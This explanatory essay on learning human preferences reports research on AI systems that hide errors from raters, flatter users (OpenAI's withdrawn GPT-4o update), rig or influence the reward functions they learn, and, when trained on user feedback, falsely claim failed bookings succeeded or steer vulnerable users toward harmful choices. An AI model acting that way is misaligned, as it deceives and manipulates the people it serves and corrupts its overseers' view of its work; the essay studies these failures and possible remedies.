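An agent trained on this person's judgements learns to hide its errors. It would stop if the person thought a silent log was more than 83% likely to hide a failure, but a suspicious person causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the person is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the person would rate that at −4.4. The agent therefore attempts the installation openly, which is worth −2.5, to show that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues prove that if training on partial views leads to worse behaviour than training on full ones, the agent must be making itself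 look better than it is, giving up too much real value to prove itself, or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the person sees.

The researchers then told the learning program what the person believed on seeing each log. In simulations, it found the best behaviour in three of four cases, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the case shown in the table, it still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had turned off error messages, so however many judgements the person gives, the program can learn only an average of what the two are worth. The person would have to see what the agent did at least some of the time, and Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few demanding full inspections with many easier partial ones.

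### A popular update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes, each of which looked useful on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The automated evaluations before the release generally looked good. In the A/B tests, which give some users a new version and compare the results, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's two posts give no figures for the ratings or the tests.

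Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and several were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody flagged flattery explicitly, and no evaluation measured it. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

More ratings would not have helped, because users might have rated the update highly whether it served them better or only flattered them.

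A test can separate these two explanations only if serving users and pleasing them call for different answers. OpenAI's staff could have written a few hundred messages from imaginary users with a mistaken belief or a rash plan, and counted how often each version of the model objected. The updated version should have objected at least as often as the old one if it was better for users, and less often if it was flattering them. This test would have cost little and exposed no real user to bad advice.

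Asking real users again later would have been slower but a better test of whether the responses helped them. A user who liked hearing that their business plan was brilliant may feel differently a month after investing in it. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Later ratings can be biased too, because people may defend a decision they regret and the most disappointed users may have left.

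OpenAI also changed how it approves updates. It now intends to let problems with behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also intends to measure flattery before each release, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let interested users try some versions early.

### One average for everybody

Suppose half the clients of a home-care company like the assistant to chat while it works and half like it to be quiet. Each client picks the option they prefer 88% of the time. A single model fitted to all their answers predicts an even split, so it wrongly describes every client as indifferent to whether the assistant chats.

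Sensible rankings of three options can combine into majority preferences that no single set of scores can reproduce. If one client ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. This possibility is one reason Xing's result from Chatbot Arena doesn't prove inattention.

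An even split can therefore mean that the options are equally good, that the difference is hard to see or that people want different things. Two cheap follow-up tests separate these explanations, if the order of the options varies so that a habit of choosing the first one cancels out:

| Why the answers split evenly | Same answer when asked again | After someone points out the difference |
|---|---|---|
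| The options are equally good | 50% | still an even split |
| The difference is hard to see | about 50% | most people choose the same option |
| People want different things | 79% | still an even split, but most people keep their answer |

Where people firmly disagree, the company should learn a separate model for each client, or at least for each group. OpenAI similarly said that one default personality couldn't suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, and that it would let them choose among several.

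People who seem to disagree may only have understood the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three people judging which answer is more helpful. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third practical. Each may answer consistently, so asking again wouldn't reveal the problem. If researchers fitted a separate model to each person, they would mistake different readings of a word for different values, when a clearer question might have produced agreement.

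### What the remedies cost

Each repeated question takes the place of a new one. In the 2025 kidney study, the repeated cases took up 12 of the 60 comparisons in every session. People also drop out of long studies. Of the 1,410 who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and only 404 of those completed at least three sessions. Those who remained may well be more conscientious than most people, in which case the instability of 6% to 20% is an underestimate.

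Leaving out inconsistent people can change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. These changes don't show that the new verdicts are better. Hard cases make people less consistent, so the filter may also remove people who saw that a case was hard.

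A gentler remedy is to estimate the noise separately for each person. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so the right answers were known. The effect of a given difference on their choices varied sixfold between people. For the smallest difference, the most sensitive person would be right about 94% of the time and the least sensitive about 61%. The most sensitive person's answer should therefore multiply the odds by 15 and the least sensitive person's by only 1.6, but an agent that assumed the same noise for everyone would use about 3 for both. Estimating noise separately requires many answers from each person, and it gives the most sensitive people the most influence on any shared model.

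Response times can also help estimate the size of a difference, which the choices revealed almost nothing about. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But response times gave only 0.035 bits per answer, and judging angles isn't the same as judging values. A client who fits Privacy may also object to an assistant that times their answers.

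Giving people time to reflect delays the agent's decision, and discarding the first ten of 50 answers wastes a fifth of their effort. Explanations directly increase people's attention, but they can also narrow what people attend to, as they did in the simulations with the coffee-carrying robot. An explanation from the agent may also steer people's answers.

Asking several people reduces the effect of independent mistakes. If three people are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if a polished presentation misleads them so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, and a larger panel is right even less often. Several raters are therefore most useful for facts that each can check, such as whether an answer contains an error, and much less useful for finding out how a particular client feels about the sensors.

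### Consent to being a test subject

The participants in the kidney study knew they were in a study. Keswani and colleagues paid them $12 an hour and had approval from a university ethics board. ChatGPT's users had less protection in April 2025. OpenAI tried the update on some of them and then released it to everyone without an announcement, because it expected the change to be subtle. Neither post describes asking the users in the A/B test first. OpenAI acknowledges that it had not yet focused on how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so it had little basis for estimating how much a bad update could harm them.

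OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to add an opt-in testing phase. Using volunteers solves part of the consent problem, but they may be more enthusiastic or more experienced than other users. A version that suits them may still harm people who would never sign up.

The home-care assistant faces a similar difficulty when it tests a day without help. Announcing the test may change how the client behaves, but keeping it secret means experimenting on someone who hasn't agreed. The assistant could instead ask for permission to make occasional small changes to the routine without saying on which days. To give meaningful permission, the client needs to know what kinds of changes to expect, how often they will happen and how to stop them. The assistant should also tell the client about each test afterwards.

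This request is also a test. Suppose clients who fit Comfort would agree with probability 0.8, those who fit Independence with probability 0.6, and those who fit Privacy with probability 0.1. With the original priors, the answer provides 0.22 bits of information, about as much as the question about the two days. A refusal raises the probability of Privacy from 0.20 to 0.45, making it the most probable model.

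The assistant should treat a client's refusal as a firm limit on what it may do, like the doctor's hard bounds in radiotherapy, and not only as evidence about the client's values. An agent that only maximised net value might use that evidence and then test the client secretly, but a secret test is more likely to hurt a client badly if they have refused.

Permission for small changes can't reasonably cover sharing the sensor data, because nobody can undo that. The client also can't give permission on behalf of other people, such as a neighbour whom the sensors record during a visit.

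## Can the agent's test change the answer it gets?

An agent that earns reward by acting on what it learns may gain by steering what it learns. Suppose the home-care assistant expects more reward from a client who wants everything done than from one who wants to be left alone. It could ask about help late in the evening, when almost any tired person would say yes, and get a misleading answer without changing the client's values. Or it could do all the cooking for three months, after which the client may have lost the habit and really want the assistant to cook. That answer would be accurate, but the assistant would have caused the preference it reports.

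### When the choice of question decides the answer

An agent that applies Bayes' rule correctly can't expect a test to move its beliefs in a particular direction. A "yes" to the assistant's question about the two days raises the probability of Comfort from 0.50 to 0.71, and a "no" lowers it to 0.23. Since a "yes" has a probability of 0.56, the weighted average is still 0.50.

Now suppose the designers have fixed the rule for interpreting answers, and 90% of clients say yes in the evening whatever they value. The assistant can predict this from experience, but the rule still treats an evening "yes" like any other. By asking in the evening, the assistant can raise the probability of Comfort to 0.67 on average.

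Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define a learning process as any rule that turns a complete record of actions and observations into probabilities for reward functions. They call a process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it will end up with. A process is uninfluenceable if it only infers facts about the world, and those facts determine how probable each reward function is. Otherwise it is influenceable.

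The running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother will certainly say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

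In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other parent. Choosing which parent to ask then doesn't change the average, so the process is unriggable. But the choice still decides the career whenever the parents disagree, so the process is influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues built a small grid to see what agents would do. Money lies one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each reward function a probability of one half.

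The researchers also tested a correction. It defines the right reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following a fixed default plan, which here was to walk straight to the mother. The agent can still talk to the father, but his answer matters only as a clue to hers. The table compares the best plans, with the uncorrected agent's reward calculated both by its own learning rule and by the mother's answer:

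| What the agent knows about the answers | Uncorrected agent | By its own rule | By the mother's answer | Corrected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | asks the mother, obeys her: 5.0 |
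| They agree, but on which career is unknown | asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | does the same: 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but its rule counts her answer only once she has given it, so it wastes four turns on the visit. In the second row, asking would settle on the doctor's reward function, which offers at most 1. By its own rule, the agent does better if it doesn't ask, which scores 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1). In the third row, it asks the father only because he is closer.

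The same arithmetic applies to a case the researchers didn't run, in which the mother is certain to say doctor and the father banker. The uncorrected agent would visit the father and take the money, earning a reward of 9.7 by its own rule. With the correction, that route earns −0.3 and going straight to the stethoscope earns 0.9, so the agent no longer gains by choosing the more convenient parent.

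### What the theorems say

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an uninfluenceable process is never riggable. The reason is the same as for the home-care averages. If facts about the world determine the reward function, the agent's actions can affect how soon it learns which reward function is correct, but not how probable each one was to begin with.

The converse holds in a weaker sense. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. The proof treats every answer the agent could ever get as already fixed. Each answer shifts the reward function, and the shifts average out to zero because the process is unriggable. Adding up the shifts from all the answers, including those the agent never sees, gives a reward function that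 depends only on the world.

With the two parents, the starting point is half the banker's reward function plus half the doctor's. Each answer of "banker" adds half the difference between the banker's and the doctor's reward functions, and each answer of "doctor" subtracts it. If both parents say "banker", the result is 1.5 times the banker's reward function minus 0.5 times the doctor's. If they disagree, the result is half of each.

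An unriggable process can still lead to bad behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding which side it plays. It gets a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, the reward is equally likely to be for a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

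A riggable process can make an agent choose an action that scores worse than an alternative under every candidate reward function. Suppose a banker's career is worth 10 and a doctor's is worth 1, there is no grid, and asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under both reward functions. If she is certain to say banker and the father is certain to say doctor, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Asking the father would have scored 1 more under either reward function.

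Under an unriggable process, the best plan is never one that is certain to do worse than another plan under every candidate reward function. The agent's actions can't change the average reward function, so a plan that is certain to do better under every candidate also does better on average. For every riggable process, some other set of candidate reward functions would make such a losing plan the best one, because when an action can shift the average, some reward functions make the shift worth more than a guaranteed penalty.

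The correction has drawbacks. Designers must define in advance what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The correction also makes the mother right by definition, although the father may know the child better. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

### When the client really changes

The parents' answers were fixed before the agent moved, and assistance games usually assume that the person's reward function stays the same too. The three months of cooking violate that assumption. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study agents whose actions can change the person's reward function. They say an agent influences someone if that person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the agent had done nothing.

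Suppose a month of cooking for themselves is worth 6 to the home-care client, and a month of the assistant's cooking is worth 2. After three months of the assistant's cooking, these values change to 1 and 9. The value of a whole year then depends on who judges it:

| Who judges the year | Client keeps cooking | Assistant cooks |
|---|---|---|
| The client as they are now | 72 | 24 |
| The client as they are in each month | 72 | 87 |
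| The client as they are at the end | 72 | 108 |

An assistant that maximises either of the last two totals will take over the kitchen, even though the client doesn't want it to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that add up clicks over time resemble the second row. The usual way of training language models, in which people judge finished answers, can resemble the third row.

The assistant's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. By the month-by-month standard, the assistant's cooking is worth 33 over six months and the client's own is worth 36, so an assistant planning six months ahead leaves the client alone. Over eight months, the assistant's cooking is worth more, 51 to 48, so an assistant planning that far ahead cooks. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the long-run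 average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead and uses this standard will cause the change.

Short planning horizons have the opposite weakness. Clickbait gets more attention today but reduces trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, and each has a serious problem:

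| Standard for judging the agent | Problem |
|---|---|
| Initial preferences | can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Preferences at each moment | rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final preferences | ignores all earlier objections |
| Preferences about the next step only | misses delayed harm and limits what the agent can do |
| Preferences the person would have had without the agent | gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
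| Preferences at each moment, with influence forbidden | often permits almost nothing |
| One privileged set, such as preferences corrected for biases | someone has to decide which set |
| All preferences the person could come to have must favour the plan over inaction | often permits only inaction |

The first standard can be unsafe even though it gives the agent no credit for changing anyone. If someone already believes conspiracy theories when the agent learns their preferences, the agent will keep showing them such material and will try to win them back if they lose interest. Learning the preferences again later may not help, because by then the person will ask for more of the same.

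An agent can also push someone away from the preferences it is serving. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An agent that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He hates being one, but the agent keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts. The same can happen if the ambition belongs to a privileged set of preferences.

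The last standard in the table doesn't require deciding which influence is legitimate. The assistant may not take over the cooking, because the client as they are now would rate that at 24 instead of 72. It may wash up if the client would prefer that both before and after any change. But if the client and the person they might become disagree about everything, the assistant can do nothing.

### Systems trained on approval

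Carroll's examples are deliberately simple, but influence has also appeared in simulations with language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Admitting the error tended to get a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. Unlike the false claim, which only hides what happened, that question may change what the user wants to something the model can provide. In another task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks,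 and many more users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this simulation was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful step had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

The researchers also varied how many users would reward harmful advice. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In that case, standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

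In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages and, in one version, on the audience's reasons as well. Another language model checked the results for problems such as false claims.

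The clearest case was the social media posts of Qwen, one of the two models. After training with the audience's reasons, its posts beat the original model's about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Across both models, both training methods and five kinds of problem, the problem became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. Training for approval doesn't always make a model less truthful, though. The exceptions were the Llama model's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% after training with the audience's reasons, even though the posts became more popular.

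El and Zou also tested the Llama model's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The share of pitches with false claims had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so false claims can't explain most of the gain in persuasiveness. The study shows that training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to real people, but not that anyone's values changed.

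Trials that did not train models on feedback give better evidence of lasting change in people. Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran randomised trials with 3,534 people, using language models adjusted internally to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, but showed growing signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. They got no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

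*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains models on the heart reactions that users give to responses, partly because these correlate with longer-term measures such as whether users keep coming back. It also lists a return visit the next day as a possible training signal. But if people can want a companion more while enjoying it less, a return visit doesn't show that the conversations are good for them. None of these studies followed real users over time while training a model on their feedback. The closest real case is still the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

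### Can designers remove the incentive?

One remedy is to fix the tests in advance. If the assistant must ask its questions at ten in the morning on set dates, it can't wait until the client is tired. Adaptive tests, in which the assistant chooses between questions, can also be safe if its rule interprets each answer correctly for the wording and the time of day. But nobody has response probabilities for every wording at every hour, so a fixed schedule is useful.

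Even with a schedule, the assistant cooks for three months between two questions, and its cooking could change the client's next answer. It could rely only on answers from before it started work, but it would then serve the client's initial preferences forever. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more broadly against fixing values in advance, because an AI system's own operation creates situations that the original values don't fit. For example, what counts as honesty becomes less clear once millions of people write with AI.

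Designers could also use separate programs for learning and acting. The learner would choose and interpret the questions, with no stake in what the assistant later earns, so it would have no reason to prefer evenings. But the assistant could still change the client's preferences between questions, and the learner would accurately record the changed preferences.

Having outsiders give the ratings is another form of separation. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share. In their experiments, using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to stop the harmful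 advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Outsiders can see that advice to take drugs is harmful, but they don't know, as the client does, how much the client's own cooking matters to them.

Asking in several neutral wordings limits what the agent can gain by choosing its words. Suppose a client with no firm preference lets an assistant do a task 70% of the time when the question begins "Shall I take care of", 50% when it begins "Who should do" and 30% when it begins "Do you still want to". An assistant that picks the wording can get the task 70% of the time, but choosing the wording at random lowers this to 50%. Conflicting answers are also a sign that the preference is weak.

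But the 50% depends on who wrote the three wordings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that even minimal changes to an interface can alter the preferences people express. It recommends making such changes deliberately, so that people's answers fit the choice model the agent assumes. That could make the answers easier to interpret, but the finding also shows that no wording is neutral by default.

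The fourth remedy, penalising predicted preference change, is the only one that deals directly with the three months of cooking. The agent would maximise

expected reward − λ × predicted difference between the person's preferences with the agent and without it

Taking over the cooking gains 87 − 72 = 15 by the month-by-month standard, so a penalty of more than 15 for changing the client's preference removes the incentive. A penalty that restarts every month is weaker because the assistant could spread the change over many small steps.

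The penalty also applies to good changes. After a fall, a client may regain the confidence to go out because the assistant walks with them. If the client would otherwise have grown more afraid, the assistant has influenced them even if their confidence only stays the same.

To calculate the penalty, the assistant has to know how the client would have changed without its influence. *PRISM-X* (2026) gives some idea of how stable general preferences can be. Researchers showed 530 people their own statements from about 22 months earlier on how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that the statements still represented their preferences. Seeing their old statements may have encouraged people to agree. Many had also presumably used AI in the meantime, so this isn't a baseline without AI.

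The assistant would also have to detect the changes it is meant to avoid. According to *HorizonBench* (2026), the same conversations can fit several different histories of a user's preferences. This means real conversations can't establish which preferences changed, so the benchmark uses simulated users.

### Is helping someone reflect a test?

Suppose the client says they want no help. The assistant asks what they would like to have energy for in the afternoon, and after some thought they ask for help with the laundry. The question seems to have reminded the client of something they care about and had overlooked, but the assistant's choice of question may also have affected the answer. If the assistant had asked which chores the client was proud of still doing, they might have refused help more firmly.

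In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, reflection is a way of learning if there is a fact about what the client would conclude after considering everything relevant, regardless of who guides them or in what order. If the conclusion depends on which question comes first, there may be no such fact, and choosing the first question partly decides the answer. An agent could check for this dependence by randomly varying the order of questions across many similar clients. It couldn't test both orders on one client, because the client would remember the first conversation.

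Finding that the order matters wouldn't show that the influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues note that influence is the purpose of some systems, such as those for teaching or therapy. They also show that changing the story but not the mathematics can make the influence in the conspiracy example seem desirable, so a formula based only on rewards can't always distinguish desirable influence from undesirable influence. They suggest having people's reward functions also score changes from one set of preferences to another. A client could then welcome questions that make them think but object to flattery, even if both led to the same request for help.

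People can also disagree with their earlier selves about which changes to their values are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who for health reasons asks her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order some. The assistant could hold her to the first request because she had thought about it, or follow the second because she now has to live with the rule. Philosophers still disagree about which changes of values are legitimate, and none of the eight standards settles the question.
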